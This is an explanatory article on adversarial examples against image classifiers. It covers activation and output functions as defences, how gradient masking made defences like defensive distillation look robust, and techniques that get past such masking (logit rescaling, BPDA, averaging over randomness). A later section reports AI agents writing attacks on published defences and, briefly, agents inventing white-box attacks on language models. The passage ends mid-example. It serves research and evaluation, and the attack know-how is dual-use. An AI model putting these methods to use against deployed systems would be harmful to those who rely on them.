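# Activation and output functions as defences against adversarial examples

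## What is an adversarial example, and which functions in a network could be changed to resist it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network mislabel the picture. Random noise does far less damage. On pictures of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half the labels correct, while deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong left none correct.

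Most defences change the network's training data or clean up the picture before it enters the network. A smaller group replaces functions in the network itself, either the nonlinear functions between its layers or the last step, which produces the prediction.

### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input to the network is a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

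A simple hidden layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$, both of which the network learns in training. A stack of such layers would be no more powerful than a single one, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Each hidden layer therefore applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, called an activation function, and outputs $\sigma(Wx+b)$. The best-known activation function is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

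The last hidden layer leaves a vector of numbers, the features of the image. One more linear layer turns the features into ten logits $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$, one unnormalised score for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

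That leaves two kinds of function to replace. One is the activation function, which acts many times over inside the network. The other is the output function, which acts once, at the end, and turns features or logits into a prediction. Softmax is the usual output function. (Some papers call it an activation function too, which is confusing, since it does a different job.)

### The definition, and the size of a "small" change

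Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and let $g_k$ be its score for class $k$. Following Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq c, \qquad d(x,x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^{3072}.$$

An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed, within a limit $\epsilon$, so that the network labels it wrongly, and that is still a valid picture. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if it has to produce a particular one.

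The distance $d$ is nearly always one of three norms. The $L_0$ norm counts how many values changed. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited by it may alter every value in the image by up to $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual limits are 8/255 for $L_\infty$, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, and 0.5 for $L_2$. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ limit, whereas an attacker within the $L_2$ limit could change a single value by 0.5, far more than the $L_\infty$ limit allows. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and $\epsilon$. None of these norms measures human perception well, and researchers choose the limits so that the true label should stay the same.

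### Finding the change

Attackers mostly use the gradient, which is also used to train networks. Training computes how a loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, changes with the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to increase the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$, which grows as the probability $p_c$ of the correct class falls.

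The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,c)\big)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method. The method uses only the sign of the gradient because an $L_\infty$ limit allows every input value to change by the full budget.

One step is crude when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one applies a projection $\Pi$, which clips the picture back to within $\epsilon$ of the original:

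$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,c))\big)$$

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit. IFGSM is nearly the same attack without the random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was reasonable for the networks they studied, but Croce and Hein later found models on which PGD fails badly because of its fixed step size or its cross-entropy loss. A defence can also make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking.

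Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the question round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, their attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

Here $Z$ stands for the logits, and $c$ now denotes a weight that balances the two aims, rather than a class. The attacker finds $c$ by binary search. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term reaches zero once the logit of class $t$ is at least as large as every other logit. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attacker seek a more confident mistake. The attack uses logits rather than probabilities because softmax pushes the probability of the wrong class almost to zero near an unaltered image. Changing the pixels then has little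 effect on that probability, so its gradient gives the attacker little guidance. The output function therefore affects how easy an attack is to carry out, which is a separate question from whether adversarial examples exist.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the weights. Query-based attackers can only submit pictures and look at the answers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish score-based attacks, which use the class scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on another network and tries it on the target, often successfully. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on separate halves of a digit dataset. Changes computed on the first network, enlarged to a strength of 0.1, gave an error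 rate of 43% on the second, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

Transfer attacks are still much weaker than white-box ones, so a defence with only transfer results has had an easier test. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when they used its own gradients, 64.2% when they used those of an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on unaltered images.

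### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best leaves the functions alone and changes the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to a training image $x$ with label $y$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, each training step runs a few rounds of PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals.

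The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained against one-step FGSM at a large $\epsilon$ learned to handle the narrow range of changes FGSM makes, but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. The large CIFAR-10 network's natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% under ordinary training. Its robust accuracy (accuracy on test images under attack) was 45.8% against 20-step PGD at 8/255. Both the robustness and the loss of natural accuracy have shaped the field since.

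### Too linear?

The case for changing the functions goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used only a dot product to argue that adversarial examples exist because deep networks behave too linearly. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Take a linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x$ on a CIFAR-10 image, and suppose that each of the 3,072 weights has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each value contributes only about 0.0003 to the score, but every contribution has the same sign, so the total shift is

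$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

If $s$ is the frog logit minus the truck logit, a lead of 0.9 gives frog a probability of 71% when those are the only two classes, and this change is enough to reverse the lead. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, which is why random noise does much less harm. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of input values, while the change to each value stays the same.

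Goodfellow and colleagues then extended the argument to deep networks. ReLU has two straight pieces, and it is popular because nearly linear networks are easy to train. If a network behaves almost linearly around an image, the sum above applies to it too, and one FGSM step should fool it. On handwritten digits, with a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a network of piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

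Using less linear functions therefore seemed to be a remedy. Their example was the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to inputs close to a stored point and give almost no output for inputs far from it. A shallow RBF network still mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, every deeper model they built with enough of this behaviour to resist attack had a high error rate even on its own training data. They concluded that there is a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, and hoped that better optimisation methods might eventually overcome it.

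The evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a ReLU network has many separate linear pieces along such paths, and more in the FGSM direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is a single linear function near the image. The two findings can both be right, since a line with many slight bends may still look straight overall. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth curves that flatten out at both ends, using changes about as small as those needed for a purely linear classifier. This is a problem for defences that only swap the activation function. Goodfellow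 and colleagues explained the result by saying that people tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the straight middle part of the curve. If so, a curved activation function is no protection by itself, because training can settle on the part that is nearly straight.

### The Lipschitz constant

The sum in the frog example has a more general form. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

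$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

in other words the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch a distance. For a linear layer under the $L_\infty$ norm, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. For the frog score that is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, and multiplying by 8/255 gives 0.96 again. The constant also provides a guarantee. If the correct class leads every other class by more than $K\epsilon$, where $K$ is the constant of that lead, then no adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$.

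What matters is $K$ relative to the lead. Dividing all the logits by ten makes the constant ten times smaller and changes no label.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75 to 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. Their product is about 790,000, far too large to give a useful guarantee. As they pointed out, a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because a single change to the input may not produce the worst case in every layer.

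ReLU's constant is 1, so it doesn't change that product, and the stretching in the bound comes from the weights. Replacing ReLU with another function that never stretches distances doesn't change the bound either, so any benefit must come from something else, such as what the network learns. One such idea is that smoother activation functions make adversarial training work better.

### A scale for robust accuracy

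Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so researchers needed a common one. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and the query-based Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The result is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may still succeed. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around it. They excluded networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard attack measures those reliably. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for $L_\infty$ changes of 8/255,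 a network from a 2024 paper, has 73.71% robust and 93.68% natural accuracy. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operator to an adversarially trained network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operator lowered this to 73.10%. Most entries score well below these two. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that 98 entries averaged 53.44% robust and 87.49% natural accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. The highest achievable robust accuracy may also be below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robustness levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some of the attacked images fool people as well.

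## How can a changed function hide a weakness instead of removing it?

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size, or because the attacker has no usable gradient. The second case is called gradient masking, and a common cause is the choice of activation or output function. To get a gradient, an attacker works backwards from the loss to the pixels, multiplying by the slope of every function on the way. Where a function is saturated, meaning nearly flat, its slope is close to zero, which makes the product close to zero too.

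### A logit gap of 150

For an image of class $c$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_c - 1)\,\nabla_x z_c + \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, with weights that depend on the probabilities. Croce and Hein point out that all of these weights approach zero as $p_c$ approaches 1.

Suppose a network has only two classes, and gives frog a logit of 150 and truck a logit of 0. Softmax then gives truck a probability of about $e^{-150}$, or $7 \times 10^{-66}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero for truck and exactly 1 for frog. Both weights in the formula are then zero, which makes the gradient zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so it returns the picture unchanged. PGD moves to its random starting point and,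 if the gap between the logits is still large there, stays there.

The picture may be as vulnerable as before. In the previous section's linear example, the frog score was 0.9 higher than the truck score, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could shift that difference by 0.96. Multiplying every weight by 167 raises the difference to 150 and the possible shift to about 160. The same change to the pixels still makes the model classify the frog as a truck, but the attacker can no longer use the loss to find that change.

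The attacker can avoid the zero gradient by dividing the logits by 15. They become 10 and 0, which leaves the predicted label the same and raises truck's probability to about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The gradient is now small but not zero, and its size hardly matters because FGSM uses only the sign. The attacker computes the change to the input on the rescaled copy and then uses it against the original network.

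The problem starts at a gap of about 17, well below 150. Above that, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_c$ to exactly 1 but can still store the probability of the wrong class, so the gradient raises the wrong logit without lowering the correct one.

Croce and Hein tested rescaling on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

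### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence that turned out to work this way is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image, for instance 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network then learns from these soft labels at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature $T$ back to 1 when the second network is put to use. The soft labels were meant to make this network overfit less and behave more regularly.

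Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed the gain to the gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. A few months later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also worked against FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the defence for handwritten digits and found why the gradients shrink. During training, softmax divides the logits by $T$, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. They stay that large when the defender sets $T$ back to 1. At $T = 100$, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Logits this large saturate softmax, as in the frog example.

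The attack that distillation had stopped changes a limited number of pixels, at most 112, to produce a chosen wrong label. At $T = 100$ it succeeded on only 0.45% of images. In its published form it used the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, and it failed for another reason. It treated every change in a logit as equally important. A logit that rises from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities, while one that falls from 10 to 0 may have a large effect, and distillation made this error much worse. (The inventors told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax output against distilled networks. There the gradients do vanish.)

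Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against a distilled network, their attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the picture. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that distillation has little benefit, if any.

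Carlini and Wagner used the logit-based attack described in the previous section and two related attacks, and succeeded on every image they tried, for both distilled and ordinary networks. They also broke distilled networks with a transfer attack that used high-confidence adversarial examples. The method's inventors accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and proposed a variant to address the failures.

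### Saturated hidden layers

The same thing can happen inside the network. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up. Nerve cells have branches that behave more like switches than like adding machines, and a small change in the input does not flip a switch that is far from its threshold. To imitate this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

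$$\lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the value that enters the activation function of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ measures how far that value is from a flat part of the function. For ReLU, which is flat below zero, $\phi_c(h)$ is $\max(0,h)$. For the sigmoid $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, it is the slope, $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$. They raised $\lambda$ gradually during training.

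On handwritten digits, under FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, saturation raised robust accuracy from 0% to 94.43% for a sigmoid network, from 0.41% to 94.59% for a ReLU network and from 5.62% to 98.45% for a convolutional network. All three saturated networks also did better than adversarially trained ones, although they had never seen an adversarial example. Nayebi and Ganguli explained this geometrically. Inside the saturated networks, the classes formed tight clusters that lay further apart than usual, and an image could move a long way in pixel space with little effect on the output probabilities.

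Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They built their own saturated networks and found that more than 98% of the gradient entries in the sigmoid network were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

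Brendel and Bethge got around this by making the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient. At an input of 20, for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to 1 and its slope to zero. If the attacker divides the input by 5, the sigmoid still gives 0.98, but its slope is now about 0.018. They computed the adversarial change on the softened network and applied it to the original, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, softmax had saturated instead, and scaling down the last layer lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

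They had no access to the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. Still, their result undermines part of the geometric explanation. Saturation flattens the output probabilities whether or not a decision boundary is nearby, so flat probabilities are not evidence that a boundary is far away.

### Squeezing the logits

A 2022 proposal returned to the output function. It puts a sigmoid, or the similar function tanh, between the logits and softmax, and applies a high temperature to it during training (50 for CIFAR-10). Suppose training at that temperature leads to sigmoid inputs of 4 for the correct class and −4 for the others. The logits themselves are then 200 and −200. Once the defender removes the temperature, the sigmoid's outputs round to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is

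$$(p_k - y_k)\,\sigma(z_k)\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last two factors multiply to zero for every class.

On CIFAR-10, at an $\epsilon$ of 6/255, IFGSM succeeded on about 96% of the images that an ordinary network had classified correctly. It succeeded on 3.1% with the sigmoid and 1.1% with tanh. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% to 3.1% with the sigmoid and 1.8% with tanh. Natural accuracy dropped from 84.0% to 82.4% with the sigmoid and 80.2% with tanh.

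In this design, the inputs to softmax lie between 0 and 1, so with ten classes the highest probability it can give is $e/(e+9)$, or 23%. Softmax is therefore not saturated, and dividing its inputs by a constant would not help an attacker. But the attacker can rescale the logits before the sigmoid, or remove the sigmoid. Sigmoid and tanh always increase, so they keep the logits in the same order. Apart from ties caused by rounding, any picture that is misclassified using the logits alone is also misclassified by the defended network. If the network really is harder to fool, the reason has to be something it learned in training. The experiments can't show whether it is harder to fool, because all six attacks relied on gradients through the added function and none used the logits directly. The paper openly describes the effect as masking the gradients, and counts it as the defence.

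### How attackers recover a useful direction

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, and four ended with 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on this, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

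If the probabilities are the problem, the simplest remedy besides rescaling is a different loss. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, $\max_{i\neq c} z_i - z_c$, contains no probabilities, so a saturated softmax cannot remove its gradient. It still depends on the scale of the logits, which a defence could in principle exploit. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits:

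$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 150, 0 and −50, with the first class correct, the loss is −150/200 = −0.75, and it doesn't change if the attacker divides all three logits by 15. Across 43 published models, average robust accuracy under the same attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with this loss.

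Some functions have no useful slope at any scale. For example, rounding every logit to the nearest thousandth hardly changes a network's predictions, but it makes the slope zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the real network forwards, including the rounding, but on the backward pass replaces the rounding with a similar function that has a useful slope, here the identity function, whose slope is 1. The resulting surrogate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps, but it is accurate often enough to lead to an adversarial example.

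The replacement should be used only on the backward pass. Using it on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well, or not at all, against two of the ICLR defences. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that BPDA works only when the original function is almost differentiable, and that it cannot make up for a badly chosen loss.

Random defences need averaging. If the network adds random noise to each picture, the gradient from one run may point in a direction that is useless on the next. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for each of $n$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and follows the mean $\bar g$, a method known as expectation over transformation:

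$$\bar g = \frac{\nabla_x L(x;r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x;r_n)}{n}$$

Averaging also helps against activation functions that jump, such as k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in a layer.

Other defences run an optimisation loop on the picture before classifying it, for example to move it onto the set of realistic images. Gradients through hundreds of steps tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, which lets the attacker skip the loop when computing gradients.

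Finally, an attacker can do without the network's gradients. They can estimate the slope by comparing the loss at two nearby points, which works for rounded logits if the points are far enough apart to cross several rounding steps. Saturated scores don't affect decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues note that even these attacks can match gradient-based ones if they run until they stop improving.

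### Warning signs

Since a masked network resists standard attacks, its figures look like those of a robust one. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Against the 2022 sigmoid network, FGSM succeeded on 4.0% of images and IFGSM on 3.1%.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients beat white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
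- An attacker with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger $\epsilon$ does not bring more successes. When $\epsilon$ doubled from 3/255 to 6/255, the success of FGSM against the 2022 sigmoid network went from 4.07% to 4.04%.

Accuracy at a very large $\epsilon$ is perhaps the easiest of these to check. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image a uniform medium grey. All test images then look identical and get the same label, which is right for at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. Any higher robust accuracy means that the attack has failed. Yet the paper on one defence, based on error-correcting codes, reported nearly 40% at this $\epsilon$. It cited the steep fall in accuracy at smaller values of $\epsilon$ as evidence against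 gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues found more such signs among thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss, although the two usually differ by only a few percentage points. The evaluation used a custom version of PGD that left out the sign operation, so its steps were tiny when the gradients were. In another defence, the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. The defence was still far from fully broken, but rescaling should not help an attack that already works properly.

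Some evaluations used attacks that were too weak or too similar to each other. One ran its iterative attacks for only ten steps and reported that its defence had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. It used several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, which usually fail together. Another reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to alter how people label the digit.

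Masking can also hurt the defender, because adversarial training needs an attack that finds adversarial examples, and masking makes that attack fail too. Adversarial training alone was more robust than its combination with many of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

AutoAttack, which includes the scale-free loss, avoids several of these mistakes, but Croce and Hein presented it as a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues explain the difficulty with an informal rule that someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack. Four of the defences they broke had also been tested with AutoAttack. It succeeded only partially on two of them, while their own attacks succeeded completely on both. AutoAttack also cannot directly test a defence that detects and rejects suspicious pictures.

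The 2022 sigmoid shows how AutoAttack could miss a weakness. Three of its four attacks compute gradients through the whole network. The scale-free loss cancels a constant factor, but it cannot restore a slope that the sigmoid has reduced to zero. The fourth, the Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that improve the scores, using 5,000 queries per image. But the scores stay close to 1 and 0 until the logits have changed a great deal, so most trials would provide no useful information. An attacker who had read the code would remove the sigmoid before running the attacks.

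### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool would ever evaluate defences comprehensively, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. They were thinking of fixed suites of attacks, such as AutoAttack. An AI agent, a language model that can run code and revise its work, can at least in principle read a defence's code and design an attack for it.

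Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark to measure this. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image-classifier defences with public code and narrowed them down to 211. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences with short, readable code from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

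Their agent worked in four stages: run the defended network, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Gradient masking was one of the main obstacles. When a defence had gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was useless as a surrogate gradient. Old software was another obstacle, and none of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

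In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. The best single result they reported on the real defences was 30%, with Claude Opus 4. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises, close to Opus 4's 79%, but only 13% of the real defences. Success on clean teaching code was therefore a poor guide to success on real research code. Some of the benchmark's implementations were simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not settle whether the method itself works.

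These models are now several generations old, and AI agents have since begun to invent attack algorithms as well as apply known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help produced white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

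## How does an output layer that interpolates from training data work?

An interpolating output layer stores some of the labelled training images, which together form the template. It compares the features of a new image with those of the template images and interpolates the new label from theirs. A softmax classifier can label a new image without the training images, because its weights hold what it learned from them.

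Wang, Luo and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known layer of this kind, the weighted nonlocal Laplacian (WNLL), in *Deep Neural Nets with Interpolating Function as Output Activation*. They wanted better accuracy on unaltered images, especially when training images were few, and its use as a defence came later. They objected that softmax acts as a linear model on the features and ignores the shape of the data in feature space. They assumed that features lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and wanted the labels to follow that surface.

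They also gave a more theoretical argument for trying the layer, though it isn't evidence that the layer works. A very deep residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, behaves roughly like a flow that carries every image to its label. If the output function already interpolates the labels smoothly, the flow needs to change little, so the weights can stay small and the simpler network may generalise better.

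### Spreading labels over a graph

Take a batch of images that includes the template, and let $x$ and $y$ stand for the feature vectors of two of them. The layer gives each pair a Gaussian weight:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight is 1 for identical features, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, and 0.018 at twice that distance. The points and their weights form a similarity graph. In *Graph Interpolating Activation Improves Both Natural and Robust Accuracies in Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang and Osher (2019) saved time by keeping only the 30 nearest neighbours of each point. They set $\sigma$ to the distance to the 15th nearest neighbour, so that $\sigma$ is smaller where the points are crowded.

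Now let $u(x)$ be the degree to which $x$ belongs to one class, say frog. For template images it is known: 1 for frogs and 0 for everything else. The layer chooses the remaining values to minimise the Dirichlet energy,

$$E(u) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} w(x,y)\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)^2,$$

while keeping the template values fixed. Each term is a penalty for giving different values to similar images. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every unknown value is zero. If the weights are symmetric, this means that

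$$\sum_y w(x,y)\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big) = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u(x) = \frac{\sum_y w(x,y)\,u(y)}{\sum_y w(x,y)}.$$

Every unlabelled point gets the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Functions with this property are harmonic, so the result is called the harmonic extension of the template's labels. In machine learning, the method is also known as Laplace learning or label propagation.

The neighbours' values may be unknown too, so the layer solves for all of them together, with one system of linear equations per class. An average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged, so every $u(x)$ is between 0 and 1. The ten values for a CIFAR-10 picture also add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest value, as with softmax, but the layer has no weights of its own to train.

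### Four points on a line

Suppose that each image has a single feature. The template has a point at 0 with label 1 and a point at 3 with label 0. There are unlabelled points at 1 and 2, and $\sigma$ is 1. Points one unit apart then have a weight of 0.368, and points two units apart have a weight of 0.018. Writing $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the unknown values, the equation for the point at 1 is

$$0.368\,(u_1 - 1) + 0.368\,(u_1 - u_2) + 0.018\,(u_1 - 0) = 0.$$

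By symmetry $u_2 = 1 - u_1$, which gives $u_1 \approx 0.66$ and $u_2 \approx 0.34$. The Dirichlet energy is 0.14, compared with 0.40 if each unlabelled point took the label of the nearest template point.

If the point at 2 is removed, $u_1$ rises to $0.368/(0.368+0.018) \approx 0.95$. The prediction for one picture therefore depends on which other unlabelled pictures are in the batch.

### Extra weight for the template

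Harmonic extension works badly when the template is small compared with the rest of the data. Unlabelled points then mostly average over each other, and the solution is nearly constant except for sharp spikes at the template points. WNLL corrects this by giving template points more influence. With $X$ for all the points and $X^{te}$ for the template, the equation for an unlabelled $x$ becomes

$$\sum_{y\in X}\big(w(x,y)+w(y,x)\big)\big(u(x)-u(y)\big) + \left(\frac{|X|}{|X^{te}|}-1\right)\sum_{y\in X^{te}} w(y,x)\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big) = 0.$$

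If the weights are symmetric, a template point counts $\frac{1}{2}(|X|/|X^{te}|+1)$ times as much as an unlabelled point at the same distance. On the line there are four points and two of them are in the template, so the factor is 1.5:

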